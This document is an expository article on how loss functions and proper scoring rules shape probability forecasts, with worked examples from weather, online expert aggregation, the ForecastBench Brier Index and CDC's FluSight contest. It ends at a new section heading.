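# How the choice of loss function shapes what an online predictor reports

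## Losses, calibration and regret in online prediction

An online predictor forecasts a sequence of events one at a time, learning how each turned out before forecasting the next. Weather services, competitors on forecasting websites and many machine-learning systems work this way. Whoever judges the forecasts picks a loss function (an older name is "scoring rule"), which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, where lower is better. A predictor paid or trained by that number will tend to make forecasts that keep it small. Under some loss functions those forecasts are the predictor's best estimates of the probabilities, but under others a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% does better by stating a different figure.

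Meteorologists encountered this problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster may let the verification system determine the forecast, by "hedging" or "playing the system". This is tempting because predicting a forecast's effect on one's score is often easier than predicting the weather.

### Belief, report and expected loss

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability of rain, q, every evening. Her belief, p, is the probability she assigns to rain given everything she knows. The scorer sees q but not p. The next day, the outcome o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry, and she incurs the loss ℓ(q, o).

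She doesn't know o when she speaks, so she has to weigh the two possible losses by how likely she thinks they are. That average is her expected loss:

L(q; p) = p · ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p) · ℓ(q, 0)

A loss is proper if honesty always minimises this quantity, that is, if

L(p; p) ≤ L(q; p) for every belief p and every report q.

A loss is strictly proper if reporting any q other than her true belief p gives the forecaster a higher expected loss than reporting p. It is improper if, for at least one belief, some other report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956. Sign conventions vary in the literature. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the score as a reward, so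 higher is better and the inequality is reversed.

Propriety is a fairly narrow guarantee. It applies only to a forecaster whose sole aim is to minimise expected loss and whose forecast does not affect the outcome.

### The Brier score and log loss

Brier's proposal was to square the error. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is

ℓ(q, o) = (q − o)²

and a few lines of algebra show that it is strictly proper. The forecaster expects a loss of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so

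L(q; p) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), is the expected loss due to the weather's uncertainty, and it doesn't depend on her report q. The first term is the expected loss added by misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. If she believes 70% and reports 70%, she expects to lose 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, she expects to lose 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is (0.9 − 0.7)².

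Brier tried his score on ten real rain forecasts from a stretch in which it rained three times. His formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score, so the figures here are halved to match the definition above. The forecasts averaged 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have averaged 0.21, and saying 20% every time, 0.22. Those last two figures differ by (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01, as the identity predicts when p is the observed frequency. By 1988 the Brier score was among the most widely used scores for rain probabilities, and the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version, according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988).

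The other widely used loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It equals −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The slope of its expected value with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. Expected loss is therefore again lowest at the honest report, so log loss is strictly proper too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that log loss is the same as the cross-entropy loss developers use to train large language models.

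The two losses penalize overconfidence very differently. The Brier score of a forecast is at most 1, while log loss is unbounded. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a log loss of about 0.61 if she reports 70%, about 0.76 if she reports 90%, about 1.39 if she reports 99%, and an infinite loss if she reports 100%, because she thinks there is a 30% chance of a dry day. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this makes the logarithmic score very sensitive to a few extreme cases. The choice of loss matters even among strictly proper losses. In the long run, they all rank a forecaster who knows the true probabilities first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders, and that no amount of data removes the disagreement.

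A small change to the formula can also make a proper scoring rule improper. Absolute error, |q − o|, resembles the Brier score but is improper, a result set as an exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026).

### One picture for all proper losses

There are infinitely many proper losses, and a single construction produces essentially all of them. Leonard Savage described it in 1971 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version. It is simplest in their convention, with a reward S equal to minus the loss. Draw any convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upward or runs straight but never bends downward. Write G′(q) for its slope at q, and set

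S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Every reward of this form is proper and, apart from some technicalities about infinite values, every proper reward has this form. A reward is strictly proper exactly when the curve has no straight stretches.

Averaging the two rewards under the belief p gives G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at q. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines, so the tangent that is highest at p is the one that touches the curve there. The expected reward is therefore highest when q = p, which is the honest report.

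For the Brier score, the curve is the parabola G(q) = −q(1 − q), and the vertical gap at p between the parabola and its tangent at q is (q − p)², the same penalty as before. For log loss, the curve is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which gets steeper without limit toward both ends. For a score that only checks whether the outcome reported as more likely happened, the curve is a V. Reports of 60% and 95% lie on the same arm of the V and share a tangent, so a forecaster who believes 70% expects the same score from either. This score is proper because she cannot improve her expected score by misreporting her belief, but it is not strictly proper because some misreports do just as well.

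How sharply the curve bends at q also measures how much weight the loss gives to people who act when the forecast reaches q. One person might cancel a picnic at a 20% chance of rain, while another covers a building site at 60%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights them by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 100 at 1%. This is a reason to prefer log loss when the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a lot.

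### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Another way to check a forecaster is to test whether she is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. This test is appealing because it needs no loss function and because users can take a calibrated forecast at face value.

But calibration is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city. A forecaster who says "30%" every evening is calibrated, but her forecasts give no information beyond that average. A colleague who can distinguish two kinds of day says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. (The overall rate is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.) Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.09, where lower is better.

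The colleague's forecasts are also sharp, meaning that they are concentrated near 0 and 1 instead of spread around the average. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness alone is worthless, since anyone can say 0% or 100%. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between stated and observed probabilities does not establish how useful the forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories. A strictly proper loss accounts for both calibration and sharpness, which is a strong reason to use one rather than a calibration check alone. Making calibration error the target can also cause problems of its own.

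The "always 30%" forecast is useful as a baseline. Meteorologists call it climatology, and they often state a forecaster's skill as 1 minus the ratio of her average loss to climatology's. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such a skill score is usually improper, even when the loss itself is proper.

Dividing a forecaster's Brier score by a baseline's, as the Brier skill score does, can reward misreporting even though the Brier score itself is proper. Suppose the score covers a single day and the baseline is a climatological forecast of a 30% chance of rain. The baseline's Brier score is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes errors on dry days count more than five times as heavily as errors on wet ones. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% then maximises her expected skill by reporting 30%, the same as climatology. The distortion shrinks as forecasts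 accumulate, because the baseline's average loss depends less on any one day. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging the Brier skill score becomes negligible in the limit, but it can still be large over short runs.

### The online protocol and regret

Unlike the discussion so far, the theory of online prediction depends on forecasts arriving in sequence. Statisticians usually assume a probabilistic model of where the outcomes come from, but Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* does without one and measures a forecaster by its total loss over many rounds. The weather may follow stable laws, change its patterns every month, or behave as if someone were choosing it to increase the forecaster's loss.

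With no model to rely on, the algorithm needs something to compare itself with. Suppose our forecaster is now one of several whose forecasts a weather service buys. Any such source is an expert in the vocabulary of the field, whether it is a person, a computer simulation or a rule of thumb like "same as yesterday". Each day runs as follows:

1. Every expert reports a probability of rain.
2. The algorithm combines these reports, using its current weights, into a report of its own.
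3. The day passes, and everyone learns whether it rained.
4. The algorithm computes each expert's loss and moves weight from the experts with high losses to those with low ones.

A common form of the last step multiplies each weight by e^(−η · loss), where η is a learning rate, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Under log loss with η = 1, the multiplier is the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so the update is Bayes' rule with the experts as hypotheses. Suppose two experts start with equal weights, and one reports a 90% chance of rain while the other reports 30%. The algorithm reports the weighted average, 60%. If it rains, the algorithm multiplies the weights by 0.9 and 0.3, then rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25. If the experts report 80% and 40% the next day, the algorithm reports 70%.

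Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight. Over T days, with q_t for the algorithm's report on day t and q_{i,t} for expert i's,

R_T = Σ_t ℓ(q_t, o_t) − min_i Σ_t ℓ(q_{i,t}, o_t)

After the first rainy day in the example, the algorithm has lost 0.51 and the better expert 0.11, so the regret is about 0.41. It can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however many days follow. To see why, consider the product of the probabilities that the algorithm gave to each day's actual weather. Under this update, that product equals the plain average of the same products computed for the experts. With N experts, the average is at least 1/N times the largest product, so taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a regret of at most ln N. For a thousand experts, the total regret is at most 6.9 units of log loss over any number of days, so the average regret per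 day tends to zero.

That argument uses no facts about the weather. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues also give a worst-case analysis, this time for predicting a binary sequence, and compare the algorithm's expected number of mistakes with that of the best expert.

Because regret is relative, an algorithm can have almost none and still forecast badly if every expert is bad. Flaws in the loss also carry over to regret. Under an improper loss, the expert with the lowest total loss may not be the one with the most accurate forecasts, and an algorithm with low regret will still follow that expert. Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, sort measures of forecast quality into a regret type, which compares a predictor's loss with that of another predictor, and a calibration type, which compares average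 forecasts with average outcomes. They prove that the two types are in principle equally able to detect bad forecasts, but the scores are not comparable in practice, so a good calibration score can't substitute for low regret.

### Goodhart's law

The weather service wants its forecaster to report honest and informative probabilities, but it can't observe her beliefs, and one dry day doesn't refute a 70% forecast of rain. So it uses her score as a proxy for honesty and informativeness.

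In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which this happens.

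- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the forecaster with the best score out of a hundred after one month is probably good and probably lucky as well.
- Extremal: strong selection pushes into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they did in the ordinary range.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that moves the proxy without moving the goal, like a teacher who raises marks by altering them.
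- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that someone is relying on the proxy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the proxy further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large.

Brier's hedging forecaster is an example of the adversarial variant, but the regressional and extremal variants need only selection pressure. A learning algorithm adjusts its parameters to lower the loss. If a dishonest report has the lowest expected loss, these adjustments will tend to lead to it, even if nothing in the system represents the idea of cheating. Under a strictly proper loss, the same process works in the scorer's favour, because Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that the expected loss is lowest exactly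 when the model's output matches the true probabilities given the information it has.

Gneiting and Raftery in effect tested this on air pressure instead of rain. They used 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each containing five computer forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the five was supposed to indicate the uncertainty, but it was too small. The typical error was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread was 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. To correct this, they centred a bell curve on the average of the five forecasts, set its width to the spread times an adjustable factor r, and looked for the r that gave the best average score. A sensible r would be somewhat above 1.

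Under four proper scores, r is between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper scores that look reasonable, it is 0.05 and 0.02. The first improper score rewards the forecast's probability density at the observed value, and the second rewards the probability within one millibar of it. At r = 0.05, the stated uncertainty is about a tenth of a millibar, although the forecasts typically miss by more than three millibars. The first score leads to such narrow forecasts because a very narrow spike gets a huge reward when it hits and no less than zero when it misses.

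This was only a search over one number, with no forecaster who could hedge. The failure looks most like the extremal variant, since narrowing a curve that is too wide improves the forecast, and the problem comes from optimizing the score fully. Meteorologists had already used the second of the two scores to assess real forecasting systems.

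## One forecaster under absolute error, squared error and log loss

For a yes-or-no event, the equivalent of the first improper score in the air-pressure test is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she said 70% for rain, she scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. Her score is 1 minus the absolute error |q − o|, where q is her stated probability of rain and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Maximising the score is therefore the same as minimising absolute error.

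### A belief of 70% under three losses

Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 70%. Her absolute error will be 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't, so her expected loss is

L(q; 0.7) = 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q

This falls steadily as q rises, so her best report is 1. She expects to lose 0.30 if she reports 1 and 0.42 if she is honest. Each percentage point she adds to her report lowers her loss by 0.01 if it rains and raises it by 0.01 if it doesn't. Since she thinks rain is more likely, each added point lowers her expected loss, all the way to 100%.

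If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected absolute error is p + q(1 − 2p), which is a straight line in q. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so she should report 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it. At exactly 50%, the line is flat and every report does equally well. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the linearity of the expected loss as the reason that absolute error is not proper.

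The expected Brier score and log loss are curves instead, and both are lowest at 70%:

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 51% and one who believes it is 99% both minimize their expected loss by reporting 100%. A builder who covers the site only when the chance of rain is above 60% therefore can't tell from that report whether to cover it.

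The problem would be easy to miss in a trial with honest forecasters, because absolute error and the Brier score rank forecasters differently only when someone misreports. If a forecaster reports her belief p, her expected absolute error is 2p(1 − p), exactly twice her expected Brier score, so the two losses rank honest, calibrated forecasters in the same order.

Squaring is also the only power of the error that makes honesty the best policy. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, work out the best report when the loss is the error raised to a power α. (They do this for forecasts of a numerical quantity, treating each threshold as a yes-or-no event.) If α is above 1, the forecaster should raise her odds to the power 1/(α − 1):

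q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(α − 1))

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance puts the odds at 7 to 3. Suppose her loss is the absolute error raised to the power α. With α = 1.5, her best report squares those odds to 49 to 9, or about 84%. With α = 3, it takes their square root, which gives about 60%. In general, her best report is more extreme than her belief when α is between 1 and 2, and closer to 50% when α is above 2. When α is 1 or below, her best report is 0% or 100%.

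In Brehmer and Gneiting's repair, which they call properization, the scorer exaggerates the forecast so that the forecaster doesn't have to. Under α = 1.5, the forecaster reports 70%, and the scorer converts this to 84% before computing the loss. She has no reason to distort her report, because the scorer already makes the adjustment that minimizes her expected loss. The repaired loss is strictly proper for every α above 1, since different beliefs lead to different best reports under the original loss.

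This treatment gives a weaker result for absolute error. The scorer would round the forecaster's report to 0% or 100% and count how often the rounded forecast was wrong. Brehmer and Gneiting note that this produces the misclassification rate, which is proper but not strictly proper. For the two improper scores from the air-pressure test, the method fails if the forecaster may choose from a wide enough range of distributions. She can then always gain by making the forecast narrower, so there is no best report to convert to.

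### Means, medians and quantiles

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, considers forecasters who must give a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres. Each forecaster has a whole distribution in mind, and the loss function determines which feature of it is best to report. Absolute error is a sensible loss for some purposes.

Under squared error, it is the mean. Under absolute error, it is the median, by the same reasoning as before: raising the forecast by a millimetre saves a millimetre of error if the rainfall turns out higher and costs one if it turns out lower, so she should stop where the two are equally likely. Pinball loss charges different rates for the two directions. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a level α between 0 and 1, it is

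α(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − α)(x − y) if y is below x.

At α = 0.9, each millimetre of underestimate adds nine times as much loss as a millimetre of overestimate. Her best report is the 90% quantile, the amount she thinks the rainfall has a 90% chance of not exceeding. At α = 0.5, pinball loss is half the absolute error, so her best report is the median.

A yes-or-no event is a quantity that can only be 0 or 1. If the chance of a 1 is 70%, the mean is 0.7 but the median is 1, because 1 has more than half of the probability. Squared error works for probability forecasts because the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of a 1. Other quantiles don't help because they are also always 0 or 1. Changing α in pinball loss only moves the probability at which the best report jumps from 0 to 1. With α = 0.9, the forecaster should report 100% whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above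 10%.

Gneiting simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show that a mismatch between the forecast and the loss function can badly mislead. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician has an average loss of 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, with an average loss of 0.96 against 0.97.

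The statistician loses because many prices are small and a few are very large, so the median is less than half the mean. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median has an average loss of 0.86. If the loss is the error as a percentage of the outcome, the best strategy is the absurd one of forecasting a number barely above zero every day, regardless of the market. Gneiting collected four surveys, which suggest that this loss is common in business. In three of them, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

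Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the loss in advance or name the feature they want and use a loss that matches it. The second option isn't available for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk, because no loss function always makes the true value the best report.

### Absolute error in language-model training

Some researchers now train language models on the same linear loss. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The standard loss is log loss, −ln p, where p here is the probability the model gave to the token in the example. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested 1 − p instead. With only two possible tokens, this equals absolute error. When there are more than two, the model minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability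 on the most likely token. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes this loss as "recently popularized".

The results depended on how well the model predicted the example tokens before fine-tuning. On mathematics, where the models initially gave those tokens an average probability of around 0.8, the linear loss was much better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five sets of maths problems after training with the linear loss, against 22.7% with log loss. On medical questions the two losses did about equally well. On puzzles made of letters drawn in text characters, where the average starting probability was about 0.01, log loss did better.

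Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how strongly each token affects the model during training. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p under log loss and p(1 − p) under the linear loss, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient is a hundred times larger under log loss. This helps if the model has a lot to learn, but it hurts if the unlikely tokens are mostly noise or incidental wording. In support of this, the Qwen model did slightly better still, at 38.2%, with a log loss that ignored tokens with probabilities below 0.2.

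The maths scores measure how many answers are correct, and a model can give more correct answers while its stated probabilities get worse. So these results don't make the linear loss a good way to get honest probabilities. If the only goal is the most likely answer, a loss that pushes the model towards it may be the better choice.

### The Brier Index

The Forecasting Research Institute introduced absolute error by accident in 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, announced a new headline score. At the time, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems 0.103, and few readers could say whether that gap was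 large, because the units are squared probabilities. The replacement takes the square root and flips the scale:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100%, and saying 50% every time scores 50%. The superforecasters' 0.086 became 70.6%, and the AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%.

The post originally said that the index "is also strictly proper" because it is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score. After readers objected, the institute published a correction on March 5, 2026 that withdrew the claim and thanked two of the readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti.

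With one question, √(q − o)² = |q − o|, so the index is 100% minus the absolute error in percentage points. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an index of 58% if she reports 70%, and an index of 70% if she reports 100%.

A second question isn't enough to fix this. Suppose that there are two independent questions, that she believes 70% on each, and that she reports q on both. There is a 49% chance that both events happen, a 42% chance that exactly one does and a 9% chance that neither does. The expected square root of her average Brier score is

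0.49(1 − q) + 0.42 √(((1 − q)² + q²)/2) + 0.09q

Her expected root-mean-square error over the two questions falls as q rises, from about 0.436 at q = 0.7 to 0.387 at q = 1. She therefore expects an index of about 56% if she honestly reports 0.7 on both questions and 61% if she reports 1 on both. She can't do better by giving the two questions different reports.

With three or more questions, claiming certainty is no longer best. If the true chance is 70%, the best report is about 87% with three questions and about 72% with ten. The institute's own calculation used the same chance, and Kučinskas and colleagues found that the best report is very close to the truth with ten independent questions.

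The incentive to exaggerate arises because the square root is steep near zero and flatter further out. A small improvement to an already excellent Brier score therefore raises the index more than an equal improvement to a poor one, which makes it worth gambling on a nearly perfect result. With many independent questions, luck hardly changes her average Brier score, so she gains little by gambling. But if ten questions all had the same answer, they would behave like one, and her best report would again be 100%. The institute acknowledges that many of its questions are not independent, but says that ForecastBench covers enough subjects and time horizons to contain many that effectively are, and that it tests each model on hundreds.

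The correction didn't change the ranking. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so whoever has the lower average always has the higher index. Taking the square root of each question's score and then averaging would have been a serious mistake, because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose two forecasters face a long run of events that each have a 70% chance, and one always says 70% while the other always says 100%. The institute's method gives the honest forecaster about 54% and the other about 45%. Averaging question by question would give them 58% and 70%.

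The square root does change the size of the gaps. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on one class of questions by 80.3% to 75.8% in April 2026. In Brier scores, that 4.5-point lead was about 0.039 against 0.059, so the AI system's loss was around 50% larger. Gaps also shift over time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the superforecasters' index on those questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty and adds a common constant before taking the root, and that constant had risen by 37%.

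Kučinskas and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the progress of AI systems and projected that they would catch up with superforecasters in March 2027. On the new scale, the same method gave May 2027. Both dates were too late. By July 2026, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

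### When proper losses disagree

Strictly proper losses all have the same best report, but they penalise other reports differently. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and two forecasters say 60% and 80%. The Brier score penalises them equally. Log loss ranks the 60% forecast higher, because that forecast adds about 0.022 to the expected loss and the 80% forecast adds 0.028. The spherical score, a strictly proper reward that divides the probability given to the outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast chance of rain, ranks the 80% forecast higher. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves more generally that, of two forecasts that miss by the same amount in opposite directions, log loss favours the more uncertain one and the spherical score the less uncertain one.

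These differences matter most when a predictor is misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the true probabilities. For example, suppose a crude rain model distinguishes two equally common situations, A and B, and has a built-in assumption that rain is four times as likely in B. It reports a probability of θ in A and 4θ in B, and training can adjust only θ. The true probabilities are 1% in A and 60% in B, so no value of θ is right for both.

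Minimising the Brier score means minimising (θ − 0.01)² + (4θ − 0.6)². The slope of this is zero when 17θ = 2.41, which gives θ ≈ 0.142. For log loss, the slope is zero when

0.61/θ = 0.99/(1 − θ) + 1.6/(1 − 4θ)

which gives θ ≈ 0.133.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of rain | 1% | 60% |
| Report after training on the Brier score | 14.2% | 56.7% |
| Report after training on log loss | 13.3% | 53.4% |

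Log loss gives the lower θ because it weights errors by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about twice as large near the reports in A as near those in B. The lower θ reduces the overestimate in A but increases the underestimate in B.

The difference is small, but it can change what people do, and which model is better depends on the threshold at which they act. Someone who takes precautions when the chance of rain is above 55% should take them in B, but will do so only with the first model. Someone whose threshold is 14% should not take them in A, but will if they use the first model.

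Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) conclude in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* that choosing a scoring rule implicitly favours some decision makers over others. They fitted deliberately oversimplified models to a million simulated cases each, using six strictly proper losses. In a setting with a special symmetry, all six losses gave practically the same model. In another setting, the model's single parameter was 0.43 under log loss, 0.57 under the Brier score and 0.65 under the spherical score. For users with certain decision thresholds, switching from log loss to another loss changed the recommended action in up to about 17% of cases.

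They also describe how to fix this by building a loss around the people who will use the forecasts. In their example, fishermen who might lose their boats want a storm warning even when the chance is low, while restaurant owners deciding whether to cut staff want one only when the chance is high. A forecaster can choose a weight for each probability threshold and derive a strictly proper loss from those weights, as long as every weight is positive.

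The same problem affects comparisons between forecasters. Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which every proper loss ranks two forecasters in the same order: one has all the information the other has, their models can express the truth, and they have no estimation error from limited data. If any condition fails, the order can depend on the loss. Patton proves parallel results for forecasts of a mean, a quantile and a whole distribution.

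The first condition can easily fail even when both forecasters are excellent. In one of Patton's examples, the first forecaster sees a signal that regularly moves the outcome up or down by one unit. The second sees only a warning of crises, which come 5% of the time and lower the outcome by five units. Some of the losses for which the mean is the best report put more weight on errors at low values, and they rank the second forecaster higher. Others put more weight on errors at high values and rank the first higher. Both forecasters make perfect use of what they know, so the ranking depends only on which kind of information the loss weights more heavily.

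The ranking of real forecasts can also change with the loss. Patton compared predictions of US inflation from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers. The professionals did somewhat better under squared error, but the consumers did better under other losses for which the mean is also the best report. Patton therefore thinks that Gneiting's second option, naming the feature and using any matching loss, is too weak, and that forecasters should know the exact loss in advance so they can decide where their imperfect models most need to be accurate.

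Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that some of the disagreement is predictable. They study forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as one for next week's deaths from Covid-19, and ask whether a loss penalizes forecasts more for being too wide or too narrow. One loss they examine is continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss, which is common in weather forecasting. It adds up, over every x, the Brier score of the forecast that the outcome will be at most x.

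Of the two most common losses, CRP loss penalizes forecasts that are too wide more heavily, while log loss usually penalizes forecasts that are too narrow more heavily. Under CRP loss, a forecast twice as wide as the truth adds exactly twice as much to the expected loss as one that is half as wide. Under log loss, if the truth is a bell curve, a bell curve twice as wide adds 0.32 to the expected loss and one that is half as wide adds 0.81. Someone choosing between two imperfect forecasts will therefore tend to end up with overconfident ones under CRP loss and vague ones under log loss.

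Buchweitz and colleagues found the same tendencies in real data. Among ten leading teams that forecast Covid-19 deaths in US states between 2020 and 2023, the four with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places higher under log loss than under CRP loss, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under CRP loss. A retail sales competition showed the same pattern. They also adjusted 30 climate models' distributions of summer temperature extremes. Replacing each distribution that was too wide with one too narrow by the same factor improved all 30 models on average by the measure that goes with CRP loss, and widening the distributions that were too narrow improved all 30 by the measure that goes with log loss.

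Buchweitz and colleagues argue that a forecaster can exploit this lean, even though the losses are proper. Suppose past data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but she suspects conditions have changed and the standard deviation is now either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. Under log loss, the best single bell curve has a standard deviation of about 1.46, so she should report more uncertainty than the past data imply. They call this hedging, but it doesn't contradict propriety, because her actual belief is an equal mixture of the two curves, and reporting that mixture, if she could, would minimize her expected loss.

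## The influenza forecasting contest that gave credit for near misses

One of the two improper scores in the air-pressure test rewards the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome. For several years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) scored a national forecasting contest with the logarithm of a very similar quantity.

CDC has run the contest, called FluSight, every flu season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. Research teams submit new forecasts each week. Until 2020 they predicted the percentage of visits to doctors' offices in which the patient had a flu-like illness. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) lists seven targets: this percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the week the season starts, the week it peaks, and the percentage at the peak. For each target, a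 team divides its probability among bins. In the later seasons, the bins were one week wide for timing and 0.1 percentage points wide for percentages.

According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, CDC judged the first season's forecasts qualitatively, introduced the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the 2015–16 season. The log score is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The modified version, known as the multibin log score, adds up the probabilities a team gave to the bin that came true and to the d bins on either side before taking the logarithm:

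multibin log score = ln(p_{y−d} + … + p_y + … + p_{y+d})

Here y is the bin that contained the outcome and p_y is the probability the team gave it. A perfect score is 0. In the later seasons d was 1 for timing and 5 for percentages, so teams got full credit for any probability they placed on bins within a week or half a percentage point of the outcome.

In an example from the rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a team gives a 20% chance that the season starts in week 44, 30% for week 45 and 10% for week 46. If it starts in week 45, the team scores ln(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = ln 0.6, or −0.51. The ordinary log score would be ln 0.3, or −1.20.

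### Why CDC wanted a tolerance

The CDC revises its figures after publication because some clinics report late. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, in a paper led by CDC staff (*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, 2019), say the contest began accepting neighbouring bins to reduce the effect of these revisions on scores. Reich and colleagues found that 10% of weekly figures eventually moved by more than half a percentage point. The share was over half in one of the ten regions and under 1% in another. In a third region, early data for 2015–16 put the start of the season in week 2 of 2016. A revision moved it to week 51 of 2015, and a later one moved it to week 4 of 2016.

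A one-week tolerance is too small to cover a case like that, and teams could account for revisions without it. CDC scored the 2015–16 forecasts against figures published in July, so teams had to consider likely revisions when forecasting, and a team that expected large ones could widen its forecast.

The other motive was to measure what Reich and colleagues call "accuracy of practical significance". A hospital planning its staffing has little reason to care whether 3.4% or 3.5% of visits are for flu-like illness. With bins this narrow, even an excellent forecast puts little probability on the correct one. A team that spreads its probability evenly over the eleven bins centred on the outcome gives the correct bin only 9%, but it gets a perfect multibin score.

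The CDC also converted average scores into a "skill" between 0 and 1 by undoing the logarithm. A skill of 0.5 means that the team typically gave a 50% chance to a range around the truth, which is much easier to explain to a health official than a score of −0.69.

### How the tolerance rewards overconfidence

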